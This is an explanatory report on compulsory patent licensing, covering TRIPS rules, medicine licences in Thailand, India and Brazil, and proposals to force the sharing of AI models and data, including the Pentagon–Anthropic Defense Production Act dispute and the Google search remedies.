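# Compulsory licensing of patents and access to AI technology

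## What is a compulsory licence, and when does the law allow one?

A compulsory licence is a state's permission to use a protected invention or work without the owner's consent, in return for payment. Governments have issued such licences mostly for medicines, where a patent can keep a drug's price far above the cost of making it. There are now proposals to apply similar compulsion to AI models, the data developers train them on, and chips. Compute is the computing power used to train or run a model. Model weights are the numbers a model has learned in training, and anyone with the weights and enough compute can run the model.

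### What a patent gives its owner

Under TRIPS, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, the owner of a patent on a product has the right to stop others from making, using, selling or importing it, and the protection lasts at least twenty years from the filing date. A patent applies only in the territory where it is granted, so an inventor who wants protection in both India and Brazil needs a patent in each. In return for a patent, the inventor must publish the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to carry it out.

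A patent does not give its owner permission to sell a product. The WTO's *TRIPS and pharmaceutical patents* (2006) gives the example of drugs, which still need testing and approval. Similarly, a compulsory licence only removes the patent owner's power to block a rival. The rival still needs a factory, a regulator's approval and the know-how, meaning the practical skill and unwritten knowledge that make a technology work.

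Under a voluntary licence, the patent owner agrees to let someone else use the invention and often supplies technical help. A compulsory licence is permission granted by the state instead of the owner, typically to a competing manufacturer that has applied for it. In government use, a government or its contractors use the patented invention without the owner's prior consent, but pay for it. TRIPS covers both compulsory licences and government use under the heading "other use without authorization of the right holder", and its main article on the subject does not use the term "compulsory licence".

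### The conditions in Article 31

That article is Article 31. The treaty text published by the WTO lists many conditions for such use but does not include a list of permitted reasons.

The authority must consider each authorisation on its individual merits, which seems to rule out licensing a whole class of patents at once. The applicant must first have asked the owner for a licence on reasonable commercial terms and failed to get one within a reasonable time. A government may waive this requirement in a national emergency, in other circumstances of extreme urgency, or for public non-commercial use. It must still tell the owner, as soon as reasonably practicable in an emergency, and promptly where it knows that it is using a valid patent.

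The scope and duration of the use must stay within the purpose of the authorisation, and a stricter rule applies to semiconductor technology. The licence is non-exclusive, so the patent owner can keep producing and license others. The licensee can sell the licence only together with the business that uses it. Production must be predominantly for the home market. It must also be possible to terminate the licence once the circumstances that led to it have ended and are unlikely to recur. This is a problem for a licensee who borrows money to build a plant, because they want the licence to outlast the loan. The treaty reduces the problem by requiring adequate protection for the licensee's legitimate interests.

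The patent owner must receive "adequate remuneration" that takes account of the economic value of the licence. Article 31 gives no formula, and authorities usually set the payment as a percentage of the licensee's sales. The owner can ask a court or another independent higher authority to review both the decision to license and the amount of the payment.

A government has much more freedom when a court or administrative body has found a practice anti-competitive than it has in an emergency, which removes only the duty to negotiate first. After such a finding, the government may skip the negotiation, ignore the home-market rule, and consider the need to correct the abuse when setting the payment. It may also refuse to end the licence if the conditions that led to it are likely to recur.

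A last condition applies when an inventor cannot use a new patent without infringing an older one. A government may license the older patent if the new invention is an important technical advance of considerable economic significance. The older patent's owner can then claim a licence to the new invention on reasonable terms.

### Does there have to be an emergency?

A country does not need an emergency to issue a compulsory licence, although many people believe it does. Article 31 of TRIPS mentions emergencies only as a reason to skip the negotiation with the patent holder. In *The Most Common Misunderstanding about Compulsory Licensing*, the lawyer Ellen ‘t Hoen gives the example of a lobbyist for PhRMA, the American drug industry's association, who described such licences as lawful "in certain instances, such as public health emergencies" and linked to a WTO page in support. On that page,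 the WTO's answer to whether there must be an emergency begins, "Not necessarily. This is a common misunderstanding." ‘t Hoen, who campaigns for access to medicines and is not neutral, suspects that the belief persists because it suits the industry.

The belief did more damage before 2001, when governments were unsure how far others would respect their rights. Early attempts to use compulsory licences met "strident opposition from industry and rich countries", according to the Boston University Global Development Policy Center (2025). African WTO members were among those who pressed for clarification, and in November 2001 ministers meeting in Doha adopted the Declaration on TRIPS and Public Health. They affirmed in its fifth paragraph that any WTO member may issue compulsory licences on whatever grounds it chooses. Each member also decides what counts as a national emergency, and epidemics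 such as HIV/AIDS, tuberculosis and malaria can qualify.

A committee paper from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, describes the right to grant compulsory licences as already integral to TRIPS before Doha, so the Declaration did not create a new right. Although health prompted the Declaration, compulsory licensing could apply to patents in any field, according to the WTO fact sheet.

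Doha did not solve the problem of countries with no drug factories, which gain little from the power to license if licensees abroad must produce mainly for their home markets. WTO members agreed on a waiver in August 2003 and later made it permanent as Article 31bis, which the Knowledge Portal on Innovation and Access to Medicines dates to 23 January 2017. Under this article, a country may license a manufacturer to produce a medicine for export to an eligible importing country. The patent owner receives one payment, in the exporting country, at a rate that reflects the medicine's value to the importing country. Members of a regional trade agreement may also pass the medicine on to one another if at least half of them are least-developed countries.

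This route carries restrictive conditions, some of which are meant to stop medicines from being diverted to richer markets. The Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) Access Campaign (2023) calls the mechanism "neither an expeditious process nor a solution". Igbokwe and Tosato (2023) also treat export licences as a failure, and argue that under the present rules countries can use them effectively only by buying jointly. Some WTO members have given notice that they will not import under the system, or will do so only in an emergency. Article 31bis covers only pharmaceutical products, so the home-market rule still applies to every other technology unless an authority has found anti-competitive conduct.

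### Three designs

Article 31 sets limits on compulsory licensing, and countries have created very different systems within them. The United States government has a standing power to use patented inventions, India allows any interested person to apply for a licence, and the European Union has an instrument that can be used only after a crisis is declared.

| | United States, 28 U.S.C. § 1498 | India, Patents Act, section 84 | EU, Regulation 2025/2645 |
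|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets to use the invention | The federal government and its contractors | An applicant approved by the Controller of Patents | A licensee chosen by the European Commission |
| Trigger | The government's own decision | Unmet public need, an unaffordable price, or no working of the patent in India | A declared EU crisis |
| Earliest date | Any time | Three years after the grant of the patent | The start of the crisis mode |
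| Talks with the owner | None required | Normally up to six months | Needed, unless no deal is possible in reasonable time |
| Who sets the payment | A court, if the owner sues | The Controller, among the licence terms | The Commission |

In the United States, under 28 U.S.C. § 1498 (*Patent and copyright cases*), an owner whose patent the government uses without a licence can only sue the United States in the Court of Federal Claims for "reasonable and entire compensation". The owner cannot get an order that stops the use. The same rule protects contractors and subcontractors when they work for the government and with its authorisation or consent. Congress made this explicit in 1942, according to Knowledge Ecology International's *History of 28 USC 1498, as reported in Zoltek Corp v US*. The statute has parallel provisions for copyright and for mask works, the layout designs of chips, so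 the government can already use all three and settle compensation afterwards. Section 1498 does not let the government license a private company to serve private customers.

In a 2025 survey by AIPPI, an international intellectual property association, the American group said that the United States has no compulsory licensing as such, only something like it in very narrow situations. Thomas Cotter, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, calls this "unduly dismissive" in *AIPPI Q293* (Comparative Patent Remedies, 2026). He grants that some of the powers the group listed, such as the government's right to step in over inventions it has funded, have never been used. But he points out that the government uses § 1498 with some frequency, and that American courts have ordered compulsory licences in antitrust cases, which the group left out.

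India's Section 84 is the most open of the three. According to IP India's *Working of Patents, Compulsory Licences and Revocation*, any interested person may apply once three years have passed since the grant, on any of three grounds: the patentee has not met the reasonable requirements of the public, the invention is not available at a reasonably affordable price, or nobody works the patent in India. The Controller then considers whether the applicant can work the invention to the public's advantage and bear the financial risk, and whether the applicant first tried to get a licence from the owner. The last factor does not apply in emergencies, for public non-commercial use, or where the patentee has behaved anti-competitively.

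The "reasonable requirements of the public" are broad. They count as unmet if the patentee's refusal to license on reasonable terms harms an existing industry in India, hinders a new one, or leaves an export market for Indian-made goods unsupplied. The test serves industrial policy as much as health policy and is not limited to medicines, though the best-known licence under section 84 was for a cancer drug. Section 92 of IP India's *The Patents Act, 1970* (1970) provides a separate, quicker route for emergencies. The central government can declare that licences are necessary, and applicants need not wait three years.

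The price ground has drawn the most criticism. PhRMA asked the US Trade Representative to press India to drop it, arguing that TRIPS does not allow compulsory licences on the basis of price. Mike Palmedo, who works on intellectual property at American University, replied that Article 31 contains no such prohibition and that the Doha Declaration lets each country choose its own grounds. He noted that French law allows licences on medicines sold at "abnormally high prices". Palmedo's reading fits the text better. PhRMA can fairly object that licensing on the basis of price makes a patent worth less, but that does not make the policy unlawful.

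**European Union.** *Regulation (EU) 2025/2645*, in force since 19 January 2026, lets the Commission grant a single compulsory licence for the whole Union. Before then, each member state could license only for its own territory, which is of little use when a product is made in stages across several countries. The Commission can grant the licence only after the EU has declared a crisis under one of three mechanisms listed in an annex, two for public health emergencies and one for emergencies in the internal market. The popular belief that compulsory licensing requires an emergency is therefore roughly right about the EU-wide licence, though it is wrong about TRIPS.

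A licence requires a declared crisis, and the Commission must also conclude that supplying the product requires the patented invention and that the licence is a last resort. It is a last resort if other means, including voluntary agreements, "could not be achieved within a reasonable timeframe and could not ensure access". The Commission publishes a notice, hears the patent owner and consults an advisory body, whose opinion it may depart from if it gives reasons. The owner and a potential licensee can reach a private agreement at any point, and the procedure is clearly designed to push them towards one. Any licence granted sets a maximum quantity and bans exports (apart from a separate route for medicines for poorer countries), and it expires automatically when the crisis ends.

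The Commission bases the payment on the economic value of the licensed activity and takes account of any public money that helped develop the invention. The regulation's preamble adds other guides: the licensee's expected gross revenue, the sum that a reasonable owner and licensee would have agreed on, and how much of its research costs the owner has already recovered. There is no fixed rate or ceiling.

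The regulation's exclusions matter for applying this model to AI. It imposes no duty to disclose trade secrets, which are valuable information protected only because the holder keeps it secret. It does not apply to defence-related products. Chips are also outside its scope, because the annex contains no mechanism for a chip shortage. An official statement on the provisional deal, carried by Press Club Brussels, listed gas, chips and defence products as excluded. Chips could still be covered later, since the Commission must review the annex by the end of 2027, with particular attention to semiconductors for medical equipment.

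### Where patent lawyers disagree

In 2025, AIPPI asked its members which grounds states should accept for compulsory licences, and received 38 reports from national groups and independent members. Flythström and Jha (2025), in *Summary Report on “Compulsory Licensing” (SQ293)*, found that a majority would limit compulsory licences to specific overriding interests: public health, environmental events, cybersecurity, the security of national infrastructure, and national defence. The groups were divided on economic security. This split matters because a government that feared dependence on a foreign technology would probably invoke that ground.

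Even when there was an overriding interest, most groups wanted a more definite ground before a licence could issue. They accepted emergencies, a patentee's failure to work the patent, dependent patents, and unreasonable pricing, which PhRMA wants India to remove as a ground. They rejected general public interest, unmet needs and public non-commercial use as grounds in themselves, although public non-commercial use is more or less the whole basis of § 1498. The groups split on whether a licence should ever apply across borders, but they agreed unanimously that the owner should always receive compensation comparable to an ordinary licence fee.

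The resolution that AIPPI adopted in Yokohama that September is stricter than the treaty in some respects. AIPPI Eesti's *AIPPI soovitused intellektuaalomandi õiguskaitse valdkonnas* (2025), a letter from the Estonian group to the country's culture minister, reproduces the text, which describes compulsory licensing as "an exceptional measure". Under the resolution, even a government that wants an invention for its own use should first try in good faith to get a voluntary licence, a step that TRIPS allows governments to skip. The members were more permissive about patent applications. Most of the groups had opposed compulsory licences on them, but Wolters Kluwer's *Compulsory Licenses on Patent Applications* reports that the French group argued for including them during the debate. The adopted resolution accepts licences on applications that an owner can already enforce with an injunction.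 The EU regulation goes further and covers any published application.

These are the preferences of a professional association and are not binding, but they suggest that the profession is reluctant to support compulsory licences. The German record is consistent with that reluctance. Cotter's Comparative Patent Remedies reports that Germany's Federal Supreme Court has approved only one compulsory licence under the Patent Act since 1949. In the resolution's final paragraph, AIPPI adds that even when a compulsory licence is granted, the patentee should not have to provide trade secrets, know-how or technical assistance with it.

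## What have compulsory licences done for access to medicines?

Governments have used compulsory licences mostly to buy cheaper HIV drugs, and mostly in the 2000s. A table in *Scope of Compulsory License and Government Use of Patented Medicines* (2025), from the South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, has 65 entries from 2002 to 2024. Of these, 48 are for HIV drugs and seven for cancer drugs, and 43 date from 2003 to 2008. About two thirds are for government use, where the state buys for its own health service. The list is only a rough guide, because some dates are for applications rather than grants and some entries cover several drugs.

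‘t Hoen and colleagues counted 100 attempts at compulsory licensing between 2001 and 2016, of which 81 went ahead (cited in *Compulsory Licensing*, Navarro and Vieira's 2021 review of the empirical research). In some of the others, the company avoided the licence by cutting its price, donating the drug or agreeing to a voluntary licence.

The royalties are low. The South Centre gives a rate for only 20 of its entries, and half of those are 2.5% or less. The rates range from zero (an Italian competition case) to 10% (a Russian licence for the cancer drug sunitinib). The payment depends as much on the price the percentage is applied to as on the percentage itself. Navarro and Vieira explain that guidelines from the UN Development Programme and the World Health Organization describe several methods. One sets the royalty at 4% of the generic's price, plus or minus two percentage points. Another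 starts from 4% of the drug's price in the US or Europe and adjusts it for what the country can afford. If a drug costs $1,000 in the US and its generic costs $50, the patent owner gets $2 under the first method and $40 under the second, before any adjustment.

Compulsory licences usually lower prices substantially. Urias and Ramani (2020), one of the studies in that review, examined 24 licences in eight countries and found average cuts of between 66% and 74%. But Beall, Kuhn and Attaran (2015) compared what eight countries paid for HIV drugs under licence with what similar countries paid on the international market, and found that the international price was lower in 19 of 30 cases. Critics, including ‘t Hoen, replied that a country can buy at that price only if no patent blocks it, and the patent was the reason for the licence. This is a good answer for imported drugs, but the comparison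 does suggest that local production is an expensive way to use a licence, since the international price was more than 25% lower in nine of the 11 cases of domestic manufacture.

### Thailand, India and Brazil

Between 2006 and 2008, Thailand's health ministry authorised government use of the patents on seven medicines for HIV, heart disease and cancer. The South Centre lists a royalty of 0.5% for each of three of these medicines. By early 2008, a bottle of generic efavirenz, an HIV drug, cost the government about 40% of what the branded version had cost in late 2006. The HIV combination lopinavir/ritonavir cost about half its earlier price.

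Navarro and Vieira report two estimates of the overall effect. Mohara and colleagues (2012) calculated that generics could save the Thai government about $370 million over five years. Yamabhai and colleagues (2011) estimated that 84,158 more patients would benefit over five years, and valued the health gains at $132.4 million. *The looming spectre of ‘non-violation complaints’*, Gopakumar's article for the campaign group Third World Network, presents the savings and the patient numbers as a single achieved result, although they are estimates from separate studies.

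Thailand also faced some harm after issuing the licences. Abbott, which owned the lopinavir/ritonavir patent, withdrew its applications to sell seven new drugs there. Sanofi-Aventis threatened to sue the Indian company that was going to supply generic clopidogrel, the heart drug. In 2007 the US Trade Representative put Thailand on its Priority Watch List of countries with weak intellectual property protection, though officials denied that the licences were the reason. The US also withdrew tariff preferences from some Thai goods, and exports of plastics, jewellery and colour televisions to the US fell the year after. However, Yamabhai and colleagues found no effect on Thailand's total exports or on foreign investment.

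India's licence for sorafenib, a drug for advanced liver and kidney cancer, produced a much larger price cut. Bayer charged about 280,000 rupees for a month's treatment, according to a March 2012 order by India's Controller of Patents. Natco, an Indian generic manufacturer, offered it for 8,880 rupees, 97% less. The Controller found against Bayer on all three grounds in section 84.

The Controller set the royalty at 6% of Natco's net sales, the top of the range in the UN guidelines, and an appeal board raised it to 7% in 2013. At that rate Bayer would receive about 620 rupees for a month's treatment, around 0.2% of what it charged for the same treatment. A low royalty is hard to avoid if the generic is to stay cheap, which is why companies do not regard the payment as real compensation. The US Trade Representative criticised India in three successive annual reports after the licence was granted.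 The licence is still the only Indian entry in the South Centre's table.

**Brazil** got large price cuts just by threatening to issue compulsory licences. According to studies in Navarro and Vieira's review, such threats helped it win a 46% cut on lopinavir/ritonavir in 2001 and cuts of 72% to 77% on HIV treatments in 2003. In 2005, shortly after the national health council passed a resolution supporting compulsory licences, Abbott agreed to cut the price of lopinavir/ritonavir by a further 46%.

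In 2007 Brazil carried out its threat to issue a compulsory licence for Merck's efavirenz, with a royalty of 1.5%. The generic cost 69.4% less than Merck's version had before the licence. Da Silva and colleagues (2012) found that the number of people taking the drug rose by about 55% in four years, and that the government saved $103.5 million between 2007 and 2011.

Vieira and colleagues (2017) compared Brazil's compulsory licence for the HIV drug efavirenz with a voluntary licence that Brazil signed with Bristol-Myers Squibb for another HIV drug, atazanavir. A Brazilian-made generic of efavirenz was available within 21 months, while the national producer of atazanavir needed 26 months just to get regulatory approval. The estimated five-year savings were $104 million for efavirenz and $17 million for atazanavir. Savings also depend on how many people take each drug and its original price,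 so the type of licence may not explain the whole gap. But the timing shows that a compulsory licence need not be slower than a voluntary one when local firms can already make the drug.

### When permission is not enough

Most HIV drugs are pills that an experienced generic manufacturer can copy. Roche's flu drug, Tamiflu, was harder to copy. During the bird flu scare of 2005, several governments signalled that they would issue compulsory licences for it because Roche could not meet demand. *Tracking Global Compulsory Licensing Trends in Biopharmaceuticals*, a paper by two researchers at the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that none of these governments got any extra supply that way. Making the drug required specialised plants and precursor chemicals that most manufacturers in developing countries lacked. Supply grew only after Roche sub-licensed qualified producers in China and India.

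Covid vaccines were harder still, especially the mRNA vaccines, which depend on manufacturing skills that the patents do not fully describe. In June 2022, long after the first vaccines were in use, WTO members relaxed some of the TRIPS conditions for Covid vaccine patents. The WTO's *Members review LDC support, discuss public health and small business IP assistance* (2026) reports that at a meeting in November 2026 some members called that decision late and limited in scope, and one blamed bureaucratic burdens for its limited use. Because the decision came so late, its failure is weak evidence about what an early one could have done. Even so, permission to use the patents would probably not have been enough to produce many mRNA doses in countries with no experienced manufacturer. Some campaigners and scholars therefore want governments to compel companies to hand over trade secrets as well.

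Drug regulation can also block a licensee. In the EU, a generic manufacturer normally relies on the original company's test data, but it cannot do so for some years after the original drug is approved. 't Hoen, Boulet and Baker (2017, included in Navarro and Vieira's review) point out that the EU's medicines law had no exception for compulsory licences. A company could therefore have permission to use the patent and still be unable to sell the drug.

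The special export route has done even less. By the time of that 2021 review, it had led to only one shipment programme, in which the Canadian company Apotex supplied HIV drugs to Rwanda. The process took about four years. In 2020, campaigners asked 37 WTO members to reconsider their refusal to import under the system. Their refusal also hurts other countries, because a generic manufacturer that cannot sell to these mostly rich markets may never make enough of a drug to bring its cost down.

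### Do threats help to produce voluntary licences?

The CSIS paper concludes from the experience with Tamiflu and Covid that governments should rely on voluntary licences, which usually come with know-how, quality control and help with regulators. Gilead licensed its Covid antiviral remdesivir to seven Indian manufacturers in 2020. Merck's 2021 agreement with the Medicines Patent Pool, a body that negotiates voluntary licences for poorer countries, allowed 27 generic manufacturers to make its antiviral molnupiravir. The strongest evidence for voluntary licences is on hepatitis C. Gilead began licensing its drugs for the disease to generic manufacturers in 2014, and a 2019 study found that treatment rose significantly more in countries covered by the licences than in comparable countries that were not.

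That study shows that a voluntary licence is better than no licence, but not that it is better than a compulsory one. The company also decides which countries a voluntary licence covers, and Gilead had left Malaysia out. In 2017 the Malaysian government authorised the use of Gilead's patent on sofosbuvir and bought generics at $33 to $35 for 28 days of treatment, compared with an original price of $11,200. Gilead then added Malaysia to its voluntary licence, including for its other hepatitis C drugs, according to research that Navarro and Vieira cite.

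There are similar cases in rich countries. After the anthrax attacks of 2001, the US and Canadian governments threatened to license Bayer's antibiotic ciprofloxacin, and Bayer cut its US price by 46%. In 2004, Abbott cut the price of the HIV drug ritonavir by about 80% for federally funded treatment in the US, to keep the government from using its rights over inventions it had helped to fund. When Israel licensed lopinavir/ritonavir for Covid patients in March 2020, AbbVie, which by then owned the drug, said it would stop enforcing its patents on it worldwide.

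The pattern is too regular to dismiss, though it is difficult to prove what any of these companies would have done without the pressure. Tamiflu also fits the pattern, since Roche sub-licensed other producers after governments had threatened to override its patent. CSIS treats this as a success for voluntary licensing, but the same facts support the view that the threats worked. A threat should carry most weight when a generic manufacturer is ready to start, as in Brazil. Few firms could make Tamiflu, so Roche may have responded more to political embarrassment, or may have wanted the extra capacity. Either way, voluntary and compulsory licensing are less separate than CSIS suggests, because the terms a company offers depend partly on what a government could do if it refused.

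### Does compulsory licensing discourage invention?

The main objection to compulsory licences is that companies will invest less in new drugs if governments can override their patents. The CSIS paper argues that uncertainty about patent protection affects where companies invest and which technologies they pursue, but it does not estimate the size of the effect.

However, the best-known study, *Compulsory Licensing: Evidence from the Trading with the Enemy Act* (Moser and Voena, 2012), found that licensing raised domestic invention by about 20%. During the First World War, the US government seized German-owned patents under the Trading with the Enemy Act, and American firms later received licences to many of them. Moser and Voena divided nearly 130,000 chemical patents into narrow technical fields, and compared the change in patenting by American inventors in fields where firms had licensed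 German patents with the change in other fields. One likely reason for the increase is that American firms learned by making products that the patents had previously barred them from making.

This is good evidence that licensees can learn from a licence, but the worry about new drugs concerns the patent owners. Nobody had planned their research around a possible wartime seizure, so the study cannot show what happens when companies expect governments to license their inventions. Chemical firms in the 1920s also faced nothing like the cost of modern clinical trials, which a company must recover from sales. Finally, more patents do not necessarily mean more useful products.

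Colleen Chien (2003) examined six compulsory licences of drug patents that resulted from US antitrust settlements between 1980 and 1997. According to Navarro and Vieira, the companies affected did not file fewer patents afterwards in five of the six cases. This is evidence against the claim that every compulsory licence harms innovation, but six one-off remedies are not enough to predict what would happen if a large, rich market routinely licensed new drugs. Most of the licences on the South Centre's list come from countries that contribute little to global drug revenue, so those licences probably had little effect on research budgets.

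### What deters governments

Trade pressure is one reason governments do not issue more compulsory licences. When Colombia considered a compulsory licence for the cancer drug imatinib, the US threatened to withdraw funding for the country's peace negotiations with the FARC rebels, and Swiss officials lobbied against the licence, according to a 2017 report by Balasubramaniam and Goldman that Navarro and Vieira summarise. Some free-trade agreements also narrow the grounds on which a country may issue a licence. In 2020, Mexico made it easier to issue licences during health emergencies, but it has never issued one, which CSIS attributes partly to its trade commitments and its ties to multinational drug companies.

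A newer worry is the "non-violation" complaint. WTO members normally bring disputes over broken rules. In a non-violation complaint, a member argues that another member's lawful measure has deprived it of a benefit it could reasonably have expected from the agreement. The US could, for example, accept that a licence met every condition in Article 31 and still complain that it had damaged the market its companies expected. A related "situation" complaint does not need to identify a measure.

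TRIPS barred both kinds of complaint for its first five years. Ministers then repeatedly renewed a promise not to bring them, until the conference in Yaoundé, Cameroon, ended on 30 March 2026 without a renewal. The US and Switzerland say that the complaints are now available. Most members disagree. They argue that Article 64.3 requires a consensus decision on the scope of such complaints and how they would work, which the WTO has never reached. The South Centre sides with the majority in a policy brief published two weeks after the conference, but the treaty text is less clear than the brief suggests. Article 64.2 says only that the complaints "shall not apply" for five years, which suggests that they apply afterwards. The majority can reply that negotiators would probably not have asked for agreed rules if the complaints could start without them.

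Members do not appear to have restored the moratorium since. They took a draft decision back to Geneva, according to The IPKat's *The TRIPS non-violation moratorium has expired*, but at the TRIPS Council in April the two sides repeated their positions. Citing unnamed participants, Kanth (2026) reported in *WTO* that the US would not accept any extension. The General Council, which can act between ministerial conferences, met in October and reached no concrete decisions, according to Law360's *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*. On 30 November the WTO's head said that no negotiating area had returned to substantive talks (WTO, *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial*, 2026). The next ministerial conference is not due until 2028.

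Gopakumar warns that any country that issues a compulsory licence now invites a legal challenge. That seems too strong, because a complainant would first have to persuade a panel that such complaints are allowed, and even if it won, the remedy would be a "mutually satisfactory adjustment" rather than an order to cancel the licence. IELP Blog's *The Future of the TRIPS Agreement Non-Violation / Situation Complaint Moratorium* (2026) also doubts that many cases will follow. The South Centre raises the more modest and more convincing concern that a health ministry with few trade lawyers may drop a lawful licence because a larger trading partner has mentioned a possible complaint.

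## Who wants to force the sharing of AI models, data or chip designs, and why?

Supporters of forced sharing in AI want to widen access to the technology, help rivals compete, or spread the profits. Courts and legislators have acted mainly to promote competition, and have required the sharing of data rather than models. The US Defense Department threatened to make one developer supply a model on the government's terms, then took a different course. Chip designs rarely come up in the debate, although the oldest precedent made the transistor patents available to others.

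| Measure | What is shared | With whom | Price | Legal basis | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon demand, 2026 | Claude without its usage limits | The US military | The contract price | Defense Production Act | Threatened |
| Bell decree, 1956 | 7,820 patents | Almost any applicant | Nothing | Antitrust settlement | Ordered |
| Google search remedy, 2025 | Parts of the search index and user data | Approved rivals | Marginal cost | Antitrust judgment | Ordered, then appealed |
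| EU search-data duty | Ranking, query, click and view data | Rival search engines | Fair and non-discriminatory terms | Digital Markets Act | Applies since 2024 |
| Neutral access | Models and cloud computing | Any customer | Equal or regulated terms | New legislation | Written about |
| Indian blanket licence, 2025 | Copyright works for training | AI developers | A share of AI revenue | Change to copyright law | Proposed |

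### Access

Few publications argue for licensing AI patents or models to poorer countries, and the literature on the subject is much smaller than the one on medicines. A government could already license AI patents under TRIPS, but that would do little for a country with no company able to use them, because the TRIPS export waiver covers only medicines.

The closest case to government use of an AI model is a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The Pentagon had originally agreed to a contract that ruled out uses such as autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth directed that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, until 27 February to accept that term.

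Hegseth threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic adapt its model to military needs, according to Axios' *Hegseth gives Anthropic until Friday to back down on AI safeguards*. His alternative threat was to cut ties with the company and declare it a "supply chain risk", which would require other Pentagon contractors to certify that they did not use Claude in their work. Officials worried about losing Claude, which was then the only model in the military's classified systems.

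Under 28 U.S.C. § 1498, the government can use a patented invention and pay afterwards, but this gives it no right to the model itself. The Korean War-era Defense Production Act instead gives the President power over the supplier. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, separates two powers in Title I of the Act. The priority power puts the government's orders first, so the Pentagon would get the same access to Claude as any other customer, only sooner. Agencies use this power regularly, including for software, and nobody disputed it in this case.

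The other power goes much further. The President can require a company to accept and perform a contract, and can allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War. Presidents Trump and Biden used the power during the Covid pandemic to control where vaccines, test kits and other medical goods went. It has otherwise been used little since the 1950s, so courts have rarely ruled on how far it extends.

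The legal dispute is about whether Claude without its usage limits is a new product. The government could argue that it is the same product, because the weights and capabilities stay the same and only the contract changes. Anthropic could reply that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted version to anyone.

The answer matters because the Act does not clearly let the government demand something a company does not already make. Some agencies believe it does, but James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, argues that Congress would have had to state such a power clearly. Under the implementing regulation, a company may also refuse a priority order for an item it does not supply, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation power arguably favours the government. His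 view seems right if the demand concerns only the contract, since the Pentagon would run the same software as before.

Forcing Anthropic to retrain Claude to remove the model's own safeguards would be much harder to justify. The government could point out that the Defense Production Act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but a retrained model looks much more like a new product. The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones, which a magistrate judge in New York refused to order in one case. Anthropic's position would be weaker than Apple's, because the FBI relied on a general procedural statute, whereas the Act expressly grants a power to compel. Anthropic could also argue that forced retraining would violate the First Amendment by making it express values it rejects. The courts have not settled whether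 training decisions count as speech.

The government did not test these arguments. When Anthropic held to its limits, the Pentagon instead designated it a supply-chain risk. A federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one in September 2026, and Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). A month earlier, a federal court in California had ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

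Threats of compulsory licences often made drug companies cut their prices, but Anthropic did not give in to the Pentagon's threat. One likely reason is that the Pentagon could not get Claude from anyone else, whereas Brazil could turn to a generic drug manufacturer. Rozenshtein observes that the Pentagon's two threats also conflicted, because it is difficult to claim that a company's technology is essential to national defence and also that the company is a risk to it.

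The Act was close to expiry throughout the dispute. In December 2025 Congress moved the expiry date from 30 January to 30 September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap spending bill, printed in the Congressional Record (2026), then moved it to 11 December. The President signed that bill on 2 September (GovCon Wire, *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*). Most of the Act's powers will end on 11 December unless Congress acts again. Trapnell's *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms* (2026) reported that Congress had still not agreed on a new spending bill as of 30 November.

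A bill in the House would renew the Defense Production Act until September 2031. It would let the President use the powers in Title I only in a declared national emergency, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). A House committee approved the bill by 41 votes to none in April, but by mid-August nobody had introduced a matching bill in the Senate. The limit on Title I may be weaker than it looks, because the President declares national emergencies.

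### Competition

In 1949 the US Justice Department sued AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephone system, to separate it from its equipment maker, Western Electric. The 1956 settlement, known as the Bell decree, let AT&T keep Western Electric but required it to license all its existing patents free of charge. These 7,820 patents, about 1.3% of all US patents then in force, included those on the transistor, which AT&T's Bell Labs had invented.

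*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger et al., 2020) measured the decree's effect by comparing how often later patents cited Bell's patents and similar patents owned by others. It found that the decree increased later invention based on Bell's patents by about 17%, mainly because of young and small companies. But there was no increase in telecommunications equipment. AT&T still dominated that market and bought from Western Electric, so a rival with a free licence had few customers. The decree is good evidence that free patent licences help newcomers in other industries, but much weaker evidence that sharing alone can open a market that a monopolist still controls.

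The Google search case will test that idea as applied to data. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search, partly by paying to be the default search engine on phones and browsers. In September 2025 he refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but ordered it to share some of its data with "qualified competitors" at marginal cost, roughly what it costs to supply the data. The judgment lasts six years. To qualify, a company must meet security standards and show that it plans to compete in search. Makers of AI chatbots can qualify, and Mehta treated them as a serious source of future competition.

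The order covers much less than Google's whole search system. Rivals get a single snapshot from the index that lists each web page's address, the dates when Google first saw and last crawled it, and a spam score. They also get user data about searches and clicks that Google uses to build some of its ranking models, with privacy protections applied. They do not get Google's algorithms or its advertising data.

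The judgment also bans exclusive distribution deals. In light of the Bell decree, this ban matters because rivals need a way to reach users as well as better data. Google may still pay for default placement. Google appealed in January 2026 and asked to pause the data sharing, and the Justice Department filed its own appeal in February.

EU legislation requires Google to share search data even if no court has found that it acted illegally. Since March 2024, Article 6(11) of the Digital Markets Act has required Google to give rival search engines access to ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, with personal data anonymised. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings to specify how Google must comply, including whether chatbot makers are entitled to the data, and set itself six months to finish. Chatbots increasingly search the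 web to answer questions, so their makers would benefit from knowing which results people found useful.

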